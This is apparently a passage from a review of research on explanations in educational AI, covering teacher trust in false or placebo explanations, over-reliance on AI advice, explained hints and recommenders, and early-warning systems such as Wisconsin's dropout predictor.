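To use explanations to judge a prediction, people should at least be able to tell a real explanation from a false one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in their 2023 study of nine university courses. They interviewed 26 university teachers of technical subjects, most of them professors or lecturers. The results cover 21 people because the first five interviews were pilots to improve the questions.

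Ten of the 21 imagined that they taught a programming course in which students watched lectures online before class, and that a colleague had made it fully online. The other 11 imagined two online courses, one in numerical analysis and one in geomatics. Before seeing any explanation, everyone picked the features they expected to distinguish students who passed from those who failed.

The teachers then saw three bar charts for each course, labelled only M1, M2 and M3. Two showed the results of LIME and SHAP. The third showed the results of the Contrastive Explanation Method, but the researchers had swapped features that indicated passing with features that indicated failing. They did not tell the teachers that one chart was false, and they shuffled the labels between courses. The table shows how many teachers trusted each chart most.

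| Course | SHAP | LIME | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, partly in class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Teachers' choices varied by course. In the first course, 80% of teachers trusted SHAP most, but in the online version of the same course, 40% chose the false explanation, more than chose either of the others. Over all four courses, teachers chose the false explanation 12 times out of 42 (29%), compared with about 33% if they had picked at random.

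Only three of the 21 teachers chose the same method for both of their courses. This is less worrying than the popularity of the false chart, because the teachers could not know which charts came from the same method, and a method may describe one network better than another.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that the teachers preferred explanations that confirmed what they already believed about how students succeed. The study's design encouraged this, because the teachers had just chosen their own list of features when the interviewers asked which explanation they agreed with most. But the direct evidence is weak, because the features teachers had picked matched their preferred explanation in only about 26% of cases. Without the same figure for the explanations they rejected, it is hard to say how much their beliefs influenced the choice.

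Prior beliefs are nevertheless likely to matter, because the teachers had little else to rely on. They could not run the model with other inputs or look at a student's work. They could only judge whether a chart seemed plausible, and a false chart can seem plausible. The same teachers readily drew ideas for changing their courses from this kind of output, so a false explanation could well affect those courses.

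An important limit of the study is that the teachers judged explanations but never had to decide whether a particular prediction was right. Most were men, and many came from the researchers' own professional networks. Teachers with less technical training might have found the false chart even harder to spot, or might have trusted none of the three.

### Real reasons and empty ones

Unlike a false explanation, a placebo explanation makes no claims that someone could check, so researchers can use it to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of seeing extra text.

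Ooge, Kato and Verbert (2022), in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, tried this with 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on a maths platform called Wiski. After each of five exercises, the platform recommended three more. It first picked seven exercises slightly above the pupil's level, then estimated how many attempts she would need for each from the results of similar pupils, and kept the three with the lowest estimates. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to see one of three screens:

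- Twelve pupils saw a real explanation. It stated that the exercise matched their level, estimated how many attempts they would need, and showed a bar chart of how many attempts their peers had needed.
- Another 12 saw a placebo: "Exercise X is recommended because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated."
- The remaining 13 saw only that the platform recommended the exercise.

The pupils then answered a questionnaire that measured trust in two ways. One was a single question about whether they trusted the recommendations. The other was an average of several scores: how competent, well-meaning and honest the platform seemed, whether they would use it again, and how transparent they found it. Each figure below is the chance that a random pupil who had seen a real explanation gave a higher rating than a random pupil from the comparison group. A figure of 50% means no difference, and an asterisk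 marks a statistically significant result.

| Measure | Real explanation against none | Real explanation against placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, average of several scores | 76%* | 77%* |
| Competence, good intentions and honesty | 71%* | 73%* |
| Perceived transparency | 84%* | 71%* |
| Trust, single question | 63% | 33% |

Whether the real explanation raised trust depended on the measure. On the single question, pupils given the real explanation even tended to give lower ratings than pupils given the placebo.

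Ooge and colleagues reasonably prefer the broader measure because trust has many sides and pupils may understand the word differently. But their average includes perceived transparency, which an explanation will raise almost automatically. In their data, transparency correlated only weakly with answers to the single trust question (0.16, against 0.68 for competence). The ratings of competence, good intentions and honesty are better evidence, since they rose too. That evidence is still fairly weak, because each group had only a dozen pupils and the test looked for a difference in only one direction.

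The placebo produced no significant change on any trust measure compared with no explanation. But pupils who saw either a real explanation or a placebo accepted more recommendations than pupils who saw neither, who more often went back to the full list and chose for themselves. A researcher who looked only at the questionnaire might miss this effect on behaviour, and looking only at clicks might lead them to conclude that an empty sentence works about as well as a real reason.

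Some pupils noticed that the placebo gave no real reason and asked for one. Another wrote "I trust the algorithm", since it had recommended the exercise. Two pupils in the group without explanations believed they had received one. Ooge and colleagues recommend placebos as a comparison in research but advise against using them in real products, partly because the placebo group gave the platform its lowest median rating for honesty.

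None of this shows whether pupils were right to accept the recommendations. Accepting a poor one wasted only a few minutes, and they mostly clicked on the first exercise in the list. Some of their teachers had also told them to drill a particular topic, so they had good reason not to spend long choosing.

### When the grade disappoints

People have more reason to read an explanation when a result matters to them and they don't like it. A university class inspired the experiment in *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016). Some teaching assistants had marked more harshly than others, and the students were reassured when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically. They were upset again when he showed them the original grades next to the corrected ones.

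The experiment took place in an open online course where learners marked one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to account for markers who were too harsh, too generous or inaccurate. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners to receive their grade with one of three amounts of information. Some saw only the grade and a sentence attributing it to their peers. Others also read that the software had adjusted it for bias and accuracy, using "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". A third group got this explanation plus the individual grades from their peers and how the software had adjusted them.

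Learners had also graded their own essays, and Kizilcec counted a learner as disappointed if the grade she gave herself was over two points higher than the one she received. He measured trust on a scale from 0 to 6 by averaging her answers to four questions about how well she understood the grading, how fair and how accurate it was, and whether she trusted her peers to grade fairly.

| Information | Trust if disappointed | Trust if not disappointed |
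|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and how the adjustment works | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, adjustment and individual peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When shown only their grade, disappointed learners trusted the system much less than the others. Explaining the adjustment removed the gap, but also showing the individual grades brought it back. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for a moderate amount of information. He suggests that the extra figures either confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result.

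With the middle explanation, disappointed learners' trust was 0.70 points higher than with the grade alone. The result looks less impressive because the other learners' trust was 0.48 points lower, which also helped close the gap. Averaged over all learners, the amount of information had no significant effect on trust. The groups were also small, with 30 to 39 learners split between the two columns.

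It is also unclear whether learners trusted the grade for a good reason. Few people taking an online course would know what an expectation maximization algorithm is, so the sentence mentioning it, though true, may have raised many readers' trust just by suggesting that something scientific had happened. The individual grades lowered trust, but a learner would need them to contest her result. If three peers gave her essay a 9 and the fourth gave it a 2, she would have grounds to object. A college that chose its explanations by their effect on trust would leave those grades out.

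The same problem arises when software, rather than peers, scores essays. In *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust*, Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023) asked students what they needed, designed two kinds of explanation, and compared them with no explanation. One was a full text about how the system worked in general, and the other gave its accuracy. Neither explanation affected students' trust or motivation, but the grade did, particularly when it differed from the grade they expected.

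The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In both, a disappointing grade affected trust, and explanations had no overall effect. But Kizilcec found that explanations had an effect among disappointed learners, which an average over all learners could hide. Conijn and colleagues were also explaining software, while Kizilcec's learners were judging a process in which people did the marking. Explaining a correction for harsh peers addresses a specific worry about unfairness, which a general account of a scoring system may not do.

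A newer result points the other way. *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, a conference poster from April 2026, reports that telling learners how SHAP works significantly increased their trust in essay scores from large language models. The researchers also measured computational thinking, roughly the ability to break a problem into steps that a computer could carry out. Learners with middling ability trusted the scoring more than those with low or high ability, but ability did not change how much the disclosure increased trust.

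This might mean that explaining how the scoring works reassures students more than stating how accurate it is. The study again measured trust by asking students to report it, so the result would look the same whether the scores were accurate or not. One of the scoring programs that Bueno and colleagues explained with SHAP, discussed in the previous section, was no more accurate than giving every lesson the median score, so an explanation that raised trust in it would have done harm.

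Designers who rely on trust ratings may also neglect the information that people need most. In *Assessing Perceived Trust and Satisfaction with Multiple Explanation Techniques* (2023), Slovenian bachelor's and master's students saw predictions of their own course grades with several kinds of explanation. They gave the highest trust ratings to a SHAP bar chart of the features behind their prediction. Statements about the model's accuracy generally got worse ratings. Master's students rated a plain accuracy percentage 4.27 out of 7 for being "underhanded", while no other explanation scored above 3.4. Among bachelor's students, the differences in trust were not significant.

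A bar chart makes a prediction look well founded whether or not it is. A student who sees an accuracy figure at least learns that the model is sometimes wrong, which she needs to know before deciding how much to trust it.

### Advice that is wrong one time in five

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people spot mistakes only if they show people some mistakes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Knows Best?*, an experiment in which participants judged tutors' praise of students. Effective praise is specific and refers to the student's effort, so "good job" on its own does not count. Two experienced tutors had labelled real examples as effective or not, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements.

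The 95 participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited through Prolific, here called non-tutors. After a short training module, they judged 20 examples on each of five screens, in varying order. One screen gave no advice. The other four showed a verdict from GPT-4 alone, with written reasons, with the important words highlighted, or with both. The researchers chose the examples so that the advice was right 80% of the time.

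Each cell gives the figure for tutors first and then for non-tutors.

| Screen | Correct decisions | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 70% / 71% | 52% / 54% | 25% / 22% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Verdict only | 70% / 74% | 66% / 76% | 21% / 13% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Verdict and reasons | 73% / 75% | 75% / 80% | 16% / 12% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
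| Verdict and highlighting | 71% / 76% | 65% / 79% | 20% / 10% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
| Verdict, reasons and highlighting | 73% / 77% | 72% / 84% | 16% / 8% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

The third column measures over-reliance and the fourth under-reliance. However, people can make the same mistake as the AI without following its advice. Even with no advice, participants were wrong on more than half of the examples that the AI would have gotten wrong, so only the increase from that level shows the influence of the advice.

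Written reasons made people agree with the AI more often whether or not it was right, which significantly raised over-reliance and lowered under-reliance. Highlighting did neither. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the verdict alone, and both took more time. Tutors took 10.3 seconds per decision with written reasons, instead of 5.9.

Accuracy hardly changed because the effects of giving reasons partly offset each other. For tutors, reasons reduced errors by 5 percentage points when the AI was right but increased them by 9 points when it was wrong. The AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, so the formula at the start of this section gives a net gain of about 2 points, too small to be significant. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, reasons would increase tutors' errors overall once the AI was right less than about 64% of the time.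 For non-tutors, the threshold would be about 69%, and many predictions about individual students are less reliable than that.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people given long written explanations tended to believe the plausible ones without examining their logic. The paper proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user trusts the system too little. This might reduce under-reliance without encouraging people who already agree too readily, but the software would have to estimate how much the user trusts it at each point.

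### Tutors and non-tutors

Non-tutors made more correct decisions than tutors, 75% against 71% across all the screens. They did better because they followed the AI more, and it was usually right. Tutors rejected more of its correct advice but accepted less of its wrong advice. Chen and colleagues call this a paradox of expertise.

The paradox depends on the tutors being experts at the task, but there is little evidence of that in the results. Without advice, the tutors scored 70% and the non-tutors 71%. Calling every example effective would have scored 65%. The groups also differed in age as well as tutoring experience, with the tutors averaging 22 and the non-tutors 39. A safer conclusion is that people who think of themselves as qualified overrule a system more often, and that this lowers their accuracy if their own judgment is no better than anyone else's.

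Research outside education supports this reading. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted. Chen and colleagues did not ask tutors how competent they thought they were, so the reading remains a guess about their participants.

No group matched the 80% that the AI would have scored alone. But the researchers knew how often the AI was right, while a teacher with new software usually does not, and somebody still has to be responsible for the errors. The result therefore does not mean that tutors should simply follow the AI's advice. The experiment also made the AI look dependable, because its first five verdicts on every screen were correct. People might have followed it less if it had made a mistake at once.

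Experienced teachers sometimes defer to AI even when it is wrong. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos gave 1,339 practising teachers in Greece a marked piece of work with a deliberately wrong grade. In the case that Silicon Canals describes, four of the five parts were ticked as correct, for a total of eight points, but the grade was five. The teachers could have found the mistake by adding up the points on the screen. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that they were significantly less likely to correct a grade that was too harsh if they thought an AI, rather than another teacher, had given it.

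That experiment varied the label on the grade and did not test explanations, but it shows that teachers may not use relevant information even when it is on the screen. It also shows that "experts under-rely" is too simple. The American tutors first saw a verdict on a matter of judgment, where they could easily believe they knew better, while the Greek teachers saw a finished grade and had to decide whether to challenge it.

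### Why the results differ

These experiments disagree mostly because the researchers measured different things. Those that reported higher trust relied on questionnaires and did not record whether the extra trust went to good results or bad ones. The study of chemistry teachers described earlier, which linked understanding to acceptance, has the same gap. Chen and colleagues separated right advice from wrong and found that the tendency to agree more often helped people when the advice was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

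Their result fits the wider research better than the more hopeful studies do. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations added nothing further. It also cites an experiment in which explanations made people accept right and wrong advice alike. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes another experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign that the AI was competent, without judging the explanation's content. When the AI was wrong, participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The pupils who followed more recommendations after reading a placebo may have reacted similarly.

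The stakes affect whether people read an explanation closely. Wiski's pupils would lose almost nothing by accepting an unsuitable exercise. The online learners needed good grades for a certificate, and the explanation made a difference to those who were disappointed with their grades. But a disappointed student's reaction is a poor test of whether the grade is right, because she is looking for a reason to accept or reject it and her own estimate may be wrong.

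Expertise probably helps only where people have information that the system doesn't. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that people's reliance depends more on whether they can check a claim independently than on whether it comes with an explanation. The teachers who chose a false chart had nothing to check it against, whereas Lena's tutor can ask her about the late videos.

Explanations can also help when they show people where their own reasoning differs from the model's, according to work cited in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*. A college could apply this by having tutors write down their own view of a student before they see the prediction. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends a stronger version, in which the software requires users to answer a question such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" before they can accept its advice. Either would take more of a tutor's time than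 reading a written explanation, and neither has yet been properly tested with student warnings.

Seeing a model make mistakes matters too, and participants in these experiments had little chance to do so. The Wiski pupils gave their ratings after five exercises, and the online learners after one grade. A tutor who uses the same warning system for three years will see some flagged students pass easily and some unflagged ones fail. If the college records those outcomes and shows them to him, he may learn when to doubt the model, with or without explanations.

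*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a registered plan for an experiment, describes a better test for grading. School teachers will grade short examples with no AI suggestion, with a suggested grade, or with the same grade and a brief reason for it. Some suggested grades will be deliberately wrong, so the researchers can count how often a reason leads teachers to accept a bad grade as well as a good one. The registry lists the trial as still in development.

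## Do explanations improve teaching and learning?

A tutor who correctly judges which warnings to believe still has to choose a response that suits the student and carry it out. An explanation can change Lena's result only through these steps.

| Step | What it would mean for Lena | How researchers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Her tutor reads that missed quizzes lowered her estimate most | Count who opens the explanation, and for how long |
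| Understanding | He can work out what the model would predict if she had done more quizzes | Ask questions that have right answers |
| Decision | He offers her a tutorial on the quiz topics instead of a standard email | Compare choices made with and without the explanation |
| Action | The tutorial takes place and she attends | Record what staff and students did |
| Outcome | She learns more, or passes when she would have failed | Compare test scores or pass rates in similar groups |

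Most of the experiments described so far cover only the early steps in this chain. The chatbot trial by Yan and colleagues measured how well people understood charts. The 114 students who rated iLLuMinaTE's feedback reached a decision, but only about an imaginary week of study.

The effect of an explanation shrinks at each step between the tutor reading it and the student passing. Suppose tutors understand half of the explanations, change their decision in two-fifths of those cases and carry out the new decision half the time, and one new plan in five turns a fail into a pass. Two more students in every hundred would then pass (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02). A college would value that gain, but a trial would need about 9,300 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 60% to 62%. The studies of explanations in this section analysed between 21 and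 158 people in total. Most used test scores or questionnaires, which can detect smaller effects than pass rates can, but a null result from a study of this size is still weak evidence that explanations have no effect.

### Ideas for better courses

In their interviews with 21 university teachers, Swamy and colleagues also asked how the teachers would use the explanations to redesign a course. Eighteen proposed at least one change. Of the ten who imagined moving a programming course online, seven would have altered the curriculum, for example by reordering the material. Among the other 11, the most popular ideas were spreading the problems differently over the course (five teachers) and shortening the videos (four).

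These proposals are decisions about imaginary courses. Nobody changed a real course, so there were no student results to measure. There was also no comparison group of teachers who suggested changes without seeing explanations, and an experienced lecturer can probably think of making videos shorter without that help.

The explanations could also show that time spent on videos mattered to the prediction without showing whether more time was a good or bad sign, which some teachers found hard to accept. A lecturer who cuts her videos because of such an explanation may be removing something that helped. Swamy and colleagues leave measuring whether such changes work to future research.

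### Trainee teachers judge what students know

In *Beyond Scores*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) got closer to real teaching decisions. They wanted to improve trainee teachers' assessment literacy, the ability to interpret evidence about students' learning and use it in teaching. Their tool, XIA, uses test answers to estimate how well a student has mastered a topic and explains the estimate in two ways.

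One explanation shows how the model's estimate of a student's mastery would change if her answers were different. For example, a student who gets only the first of three questions right has an estimated mastery of 40%. If she had got only the second right, the estimate would be 34%, so the first question counts for more. The other explanation starts from the teacher's own estimate. If the model's estimate is 52% and the teacher thinks it should be 34%, the tool shows the answers predicted for a student at 34%, in this case three wrong answers. One trainee said that a display like this made her question her own judgment.

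The researchers randomly divided 21 trainees into three groups of seven. Everyone judged two students' mastery without help, tried out the full tool, and then judged new students. For the new students, one group had no tool, another had only the tool's statistics (such as how hard each question was), and the third had both the statistics and the explanations. The table shows how each group changed. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change within a group.

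| | No tool | Statistics | Statistics and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection (seven-point scale) | +0.04 | +0.70* | +0.86* |
| Self-regulation (seven-point scale) | +0.13 | +0.81* | +0.93* |
| Awareness of what assessment is for (seven-point scale) | +0.25 | +0.34 | +0.68* |
| Average error in judging mastery (scale from 0 to 1) | −0.013 | −0.033 | −0.063* |

Only the third row shows a significant advantage of explanations over statistics alone. Statistics alone did nearly as well on reflection and self-regulation. In the last row, only the trainees with explanations became significantly more accurate, but the groups' improvements did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.46 for explanations against no tool). With seven people in each group, only a very large difference would have been significant.

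The accuracy result has a further problem. Nobody can observe mastery directly, so Wei and colleagues took the "correct" values from the same kind of neural model that runs the tool, after giving it about 25 answers per student on each topic. The trainees who studied the model's reasoning may therefore have learned to match the model's estimates, which is an improvement only if those estimates are right. The estimates did rise and fall with the students' share of correct answers, which is some reassurance, but a teacher could have checked that share without a model.

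### Explaining a tutor's hints

Studies of students can measure learning itself. In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) studied a program that teaches students an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, where the goal is to find values that obey a set of rules, as in a sudoku. The program tracks how each student uses its buttons. If her behaviour resembles that of earlier students who learned little, it gives her a hint, such as to reset the problem less often.

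A student could open up to six pages from the hint about why and how the program had chosen it. One page showed the calculation. Each pattern of behaviour has a weight, and the program adds the weights of the patterns that match the student and divides by the total for the group. A student whose matching patterns weigh 432 out of 1,383 scores 0.31 for "lower learning", and she scores 0 for "higher learning" if none of that group's patterns match. These explanations come from the model itself, so they are more trustworthy than most, although the designers left out some of the harder parts, such as how the program found the two groups.

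Of the 72 university students who took part, 25 did well enough to get no hints. That left 30 with access to explanations and 17 without. Six of the 30 never opened one, and the researchers dropped them from the comparison. They measured learning as

gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before).

The average gain was 0.49 for the 24 students who had opened explanations and 0.45 for the 17 who had none. The difference was very small (d = 0.12) and not significant (p = 0.7). But the students with explanations trusted the hints more, found them more helpful and felt more willing to use them again. They did not report a significantly better understanding of why they had received the hints, which is surprising because all six pages were about that.

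An earlier experiment with the same program had shown that students learned more with the hints than without them. Explaining the hints added no measurable benefit on average.

The average may hide differences between students. Students low in conscientiousness, a trait that includes diligence and self-control, tended to learn more with explanations, while highly conscientious students tended to learn less. Conati and colleagues suggest that diligent students follow hints without being given a reason, but others need one. Students who enjoy demanding mental work spent longer on the explanations. With explanations, strong readers found the hints less confusing and weak readers found them more so.

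The result on conscientiousness is shaky, however. The researchers tested 11 traits and abilities for an effect on learning, and only conscientiousness was significant (p = 0.035). If none of the 11 had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result being significant at the 0.05 level would still be 43%.

In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) followed up the earlier study by recruiting only students who scored low on both conscientiousness and enjoyment of mental work, because its results suggested that such students would benefit from explanations but not read them. For 20 students, the first page of the explanation opened automatically next to each hint, and if they tried to close it within 27 seconds, a message asked them to stay. The other 16 had to click to see it, as in the earlier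 study.

The students who got the page automatically spent an average of 34 seconds on explanations per hint, compared with 7 seconds in the other group. Their learning gain was 0.7, versus 0.2 in the other group (d = 2.88). The warning message contributed little, since seven of the ten students who saw it closed the window anyway.

An effect of 2.88 is hard to believe. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review put the benefit of one-to-one human tutoring at about 0.8. A window that opens automatically is unlikely to do more than three times as much, so the true effect is probably much smaller, if there is one. The study also had no group without explanations and no placebo. The extra window may have helped by making students stop and think about the hint, so asking them to read the hint twice might have worked too. In the group that had to click for explanations, the two students who spent by far the longest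 on them learned very little.

Still, the two experiments together suggest that a good explanation might show no effect because students don't open it. In the second, nine of the 16 students who had to click a button to see an explanation never did. Three of them had not noticed the button.

### Recommended exercises in seven Japanese classes

Both of those studies took place in a laboratory and lasted under three hours. *Beyond recommendation acceptance* (Dai, Takami and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in a Japanese high school, where first-year students had to do 30 maths exercises over a short holiday. The teachers chose 20 and a recommender system suggested the other 10.

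The recommender is an interpretable model. It identifies the concepts in each exercise, such as "set" and "positive divisor", and estimates a student's mastery of a concept from how often she has answered exercises on it correctly. From that it calculates how likely she is to solve a new exercise and how much her mastery would rise if she did. Students in three classes saw these estimates next to the recommendations, along with a panel showing their current mastery of each concept. Students in four classes saw only the links.

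The researchers compared a school test after the holiday with a midterm from two months earlier, measuring each student's position relative to the others in standard deviations. Students who received explanations moved up by 0.13, while those who didn't moved down by the same amount. The difference is an effect size of about 0.27, which would be respectable for a few lines of on-screen text.

The evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests, for several reasons. The reported p-value of 0.048 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only improvements. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.096. The researchers also randomly assigned whole classes but analysed the students as if they had assigned each one separately. Students in a class share a teacher and a timetable, so their results tend to move together, and the effective number of students is roughly

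N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where N is the number of students, m is the size of a class and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between classes. The analysis covered 158 students, or about 23 per class. If ρ were just 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 50 independent students, and the result would be nowhere near significant.

Those 158 students were the ones who had opened the recommendation page and taken both tests. They made up 65% of the classes with explanations but 51% of the classes without them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways besides whether they saw explanations.

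If the effect is real, it did not come from more practice. Both groups solved about 28 exercises, and the group with explanations solved slightly fewer of the recommended ones. Dai and colleagues think seeing their mastery of each concept helped students notice their weak points. In line with this, weaker students who viewed more recommendations improved more (a correlation of 0.37), but the number of recommended exercises they solved made no clear difference. Stronger students did not show this pattern. The weaker students who viewed more recommendations may also have been trying harder.

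*Investigation on Practical Effects of the Explanation in a K-12 Math Recommender* (Dai, Takami and colleagues, 2022) appears to be an earlier report of the same trial. In it, students given explanations clicked on 26% of recommendations and the others on 15%, a significant difference. In the 2024 paper, the students were selected differently, and the rates were 17.5% and 12.6%, which was not a significant difference. The result is weak evidence because it depends so much on which students are counted.

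### A better test score but not a better text

An explanation may also teach something that doesn't show in the current task. In *When learning analytics dashboard is explainable*, Chen (2025) had 39 university students, none native English speakers, write the abstract of a research paper with the help of a chatbot. All of them had a dashboard that charted their progress and automatically scored their writing. For 22 students, chosen at random, the dashboard also explained each score, suggested improvements and answered questions about them.

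| | With explanations (22) | Charts only (17) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the abstract, out of 21 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 0.520 |
| Test on how to write abstracts, out of 100 | 90.0 | 81.8 | 0.026 |

The explanations did not lead to significantly better abstracts, and the difference was small (d of about 0.2, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations). Students who received explanations did better on the knowledge test, averaging slightly less than one more correct answer out of ten multiple-choice questions (d of about 0.75).

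Chen concludes that explanations promote deeper learning. This may be true, but the paper reports no pre-test, and with groups this small, one group may have known more to begin with. It is also unclear which part of the explanation helped. To explain why an abstract scored badly on its statement of purpose, the software has to describe what a good statement of purpose looks like, which is the kind of thing the test asked about. The students with explanations therefore got an extra lesson in writing abstracts. They might have learned as much from a handout, and they would have learned it even if the explanation was wrong about how the software arrived at the score.

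This doesn't make the explanation less useful to the student, but it suggests that explanations are most likely to improve learning when they are about the subject being taught, and Lena's waterfall plot contains nothing about her course's subject.

### Early warning systems in use

Colleges and schools have used risk predictions on a far larger scale than any of these experiments, and some have followed the results for years. Nearly all of the evidence is about the predictions, alone or combined with help, not the explanations.

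The best-known system is Purdue University's Course Signals, which dates from 2007. It gave each student a red, yellow or green light for a course, and instructors followed up with emails or an invitation to talk. According to *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024), Arnold and Pistilli's study of the system used demographic data, earlier academic records and activity in the online course to identify students at risk. In 2012, Arnold and Pistilli drew other universities' attention by reporting that students who had taken a Signals course were more likely to stay at Purdue, and that those who had taken two or more were the most likely to stay.

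In 2013 Michael Caulfield, a specialist in educational technology, pointed out that staying enrolled might lead students to take more Signals courses, rather than the other way around, because a student who drops out early has little time to take a second one. A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. A college has 1,000 new students, 200 of whom leave after the first year whatever happens. Each year, every student has an even chance of taking a Signals course, and the courses have no effect.

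| Signals courses taken | Left after one year | Stayed | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 67% |
| One | 100 | 400 | 80% |
| Two | 0 | 200 | 100% |

Alfred Essa, another critic, got the same kind of pattern from a computer simulation. The criticism shows that this comparison could not establish whether Course Signals kept students at Purdue, though it may have done so. Arnold and Pistilli also reported better grades than in earlier semesters of the same courses. Caulfield's argument does not apply to that finding, but courses can change between semesters for many reasons. Purdue compared courses with and without the system, and nobody tested whether students did better when they knew why their light was red.

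The Open University gives its teachers weekly predictions of which students will fail or not submit their next assignment. Christothea Herodotou and colleagues published two studies of this system in 2019, one with 59 teachers and 1,325 students and the other with 559 teachers, 189 of whom had access to the predictions. In both, students tended to do better when their teachers used the system regularly. But the teachers chose how often to log in, so the regular users may simply be those who monitor their students more closely. Neither study compared predictions with and without reasons.

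Randomised trials avoid the bias that arises when users choose whether to log in, and their results are mixed. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, summarise one with 73 American schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence but no fewer suspensions or students with low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that these schools also had fewer failed courses. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results. At a large Dutch university, Plak and colleagues (2022) gave counsellors risk information about some first-year students and not others. The system identified at-risk students well, but the counselling they received did not reduce dropout or low grades.

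### Wisconsin's high-risk label

Perdomo and colleagues' study is the largest. Starting in 2012, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction used a set of complex models with over 40 features to predict whether each middle-school student would finish high school on time. Schools saw a score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. The department compared the system to a "check engine" light, which signals that the driver should take a closer look.

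The labels sorted students well. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, against 83% at moderate risk and just under 70% at high risk. To find out whether the labels also did any good, the researchers used the fact that a student just below the cut-off hardly differs from one just above it, except in the label. They fitted this equation to students very close to the line between moderate and high risk:

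graduated = α + τH + γ(u − 0.785) + βH(u − 0.785).

Here u is the student's predicted chance of graduating plus a small margin for error, and 0.785 is the cut-off. H is 1 for students whose u is below the cut-off, who get the high-risk label, and 0 for the rest. The terms with γ and β account for students with higher scores graduating more often anyway. τ is the jump at the cut-off, which is the effect of the label.

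For the 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cutoff for the high-risk label, the estimated effect of the label was a 4.8 percentage point increase in the graduation rate. That would be a valuable gain, about as large as the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect. The estimated effect of being labelled moderate rather than low risk was 2.2 points, and it was even less certain.

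This analysis tests the effect of a label by comparing students on either side of the line, who had nearly the same scores. It doesn't test whether seeing reasons helped, because the researchers did not compare schools that saw them with schools that didn't. It also doesn't test whether the system as a whole was better than having no system, because the students just above the line had a label too.

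The Wisconsin DPI withdrew the scores in October 2023. It told schools in a letter that it wanted to explore tools that better met the needs of staff and students.

### Telling a student that she is at risk

A warning that a student is unlikely to graduate is meant to prompt the school to help her graduate, which would make the prediction wrong. But the warning could also make her less likely to graduate if she gives up or her teachers expect less of her.

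Some former Wisconsin students fear that being labelled high-risk can hold students back. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, who thinks her schools probably counted her as high-risk, credits her success to people who gave her a second chance. Of students with the label, she said, "you're not even giving them a chance". In another Markup article, *We're Not Living a "Predicted" Life* (2023), two Black students who had worked while finishing high school called the words "high risk" unmotivating. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues more generally that dropout predictions, however accurate, continue an old stigma against the "dropout".

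The Wisconsin numbers give these students some support. Roughly two-thirds of those labelled high-risk graduated on time, so the label, read as a forecast, was wrong about most of them. The scores also understated students' chances of graduating, more so for White students. Among students who had an 80% chance of graduating, White students had scores of about 0.35 and others about 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have offered help to White students before others who needed it just as much.

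But the same data suggest that the label did not do serious harm on average. If teachers had given up on the students they saw marked as high-risk, those students should have graduated less often than nearly identical students marked as moderate-risk. They are instead estimated to have graduated more often, and a drop of more than two points is unlikely. This is a net effect, so some students may have been harmed while others benefited. It is also weak evidence about students who know their own label, because many in Wisconsin were surprised to learn from the press that the system existed.

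At Purdue, the students did see their lights. Another American project, described by Jayaprakash and colleagues in 2014, sent messages to students whom a model had identified as at risk in their course. These students got somewhat better grades than a control group, but more of them withdrew. A student may withdraw because she is discouraged, or she may sensibly be avoiding a fail on her record. The withdrawals also make the grades harder to interpret, since the average rises if the weakest students leave.

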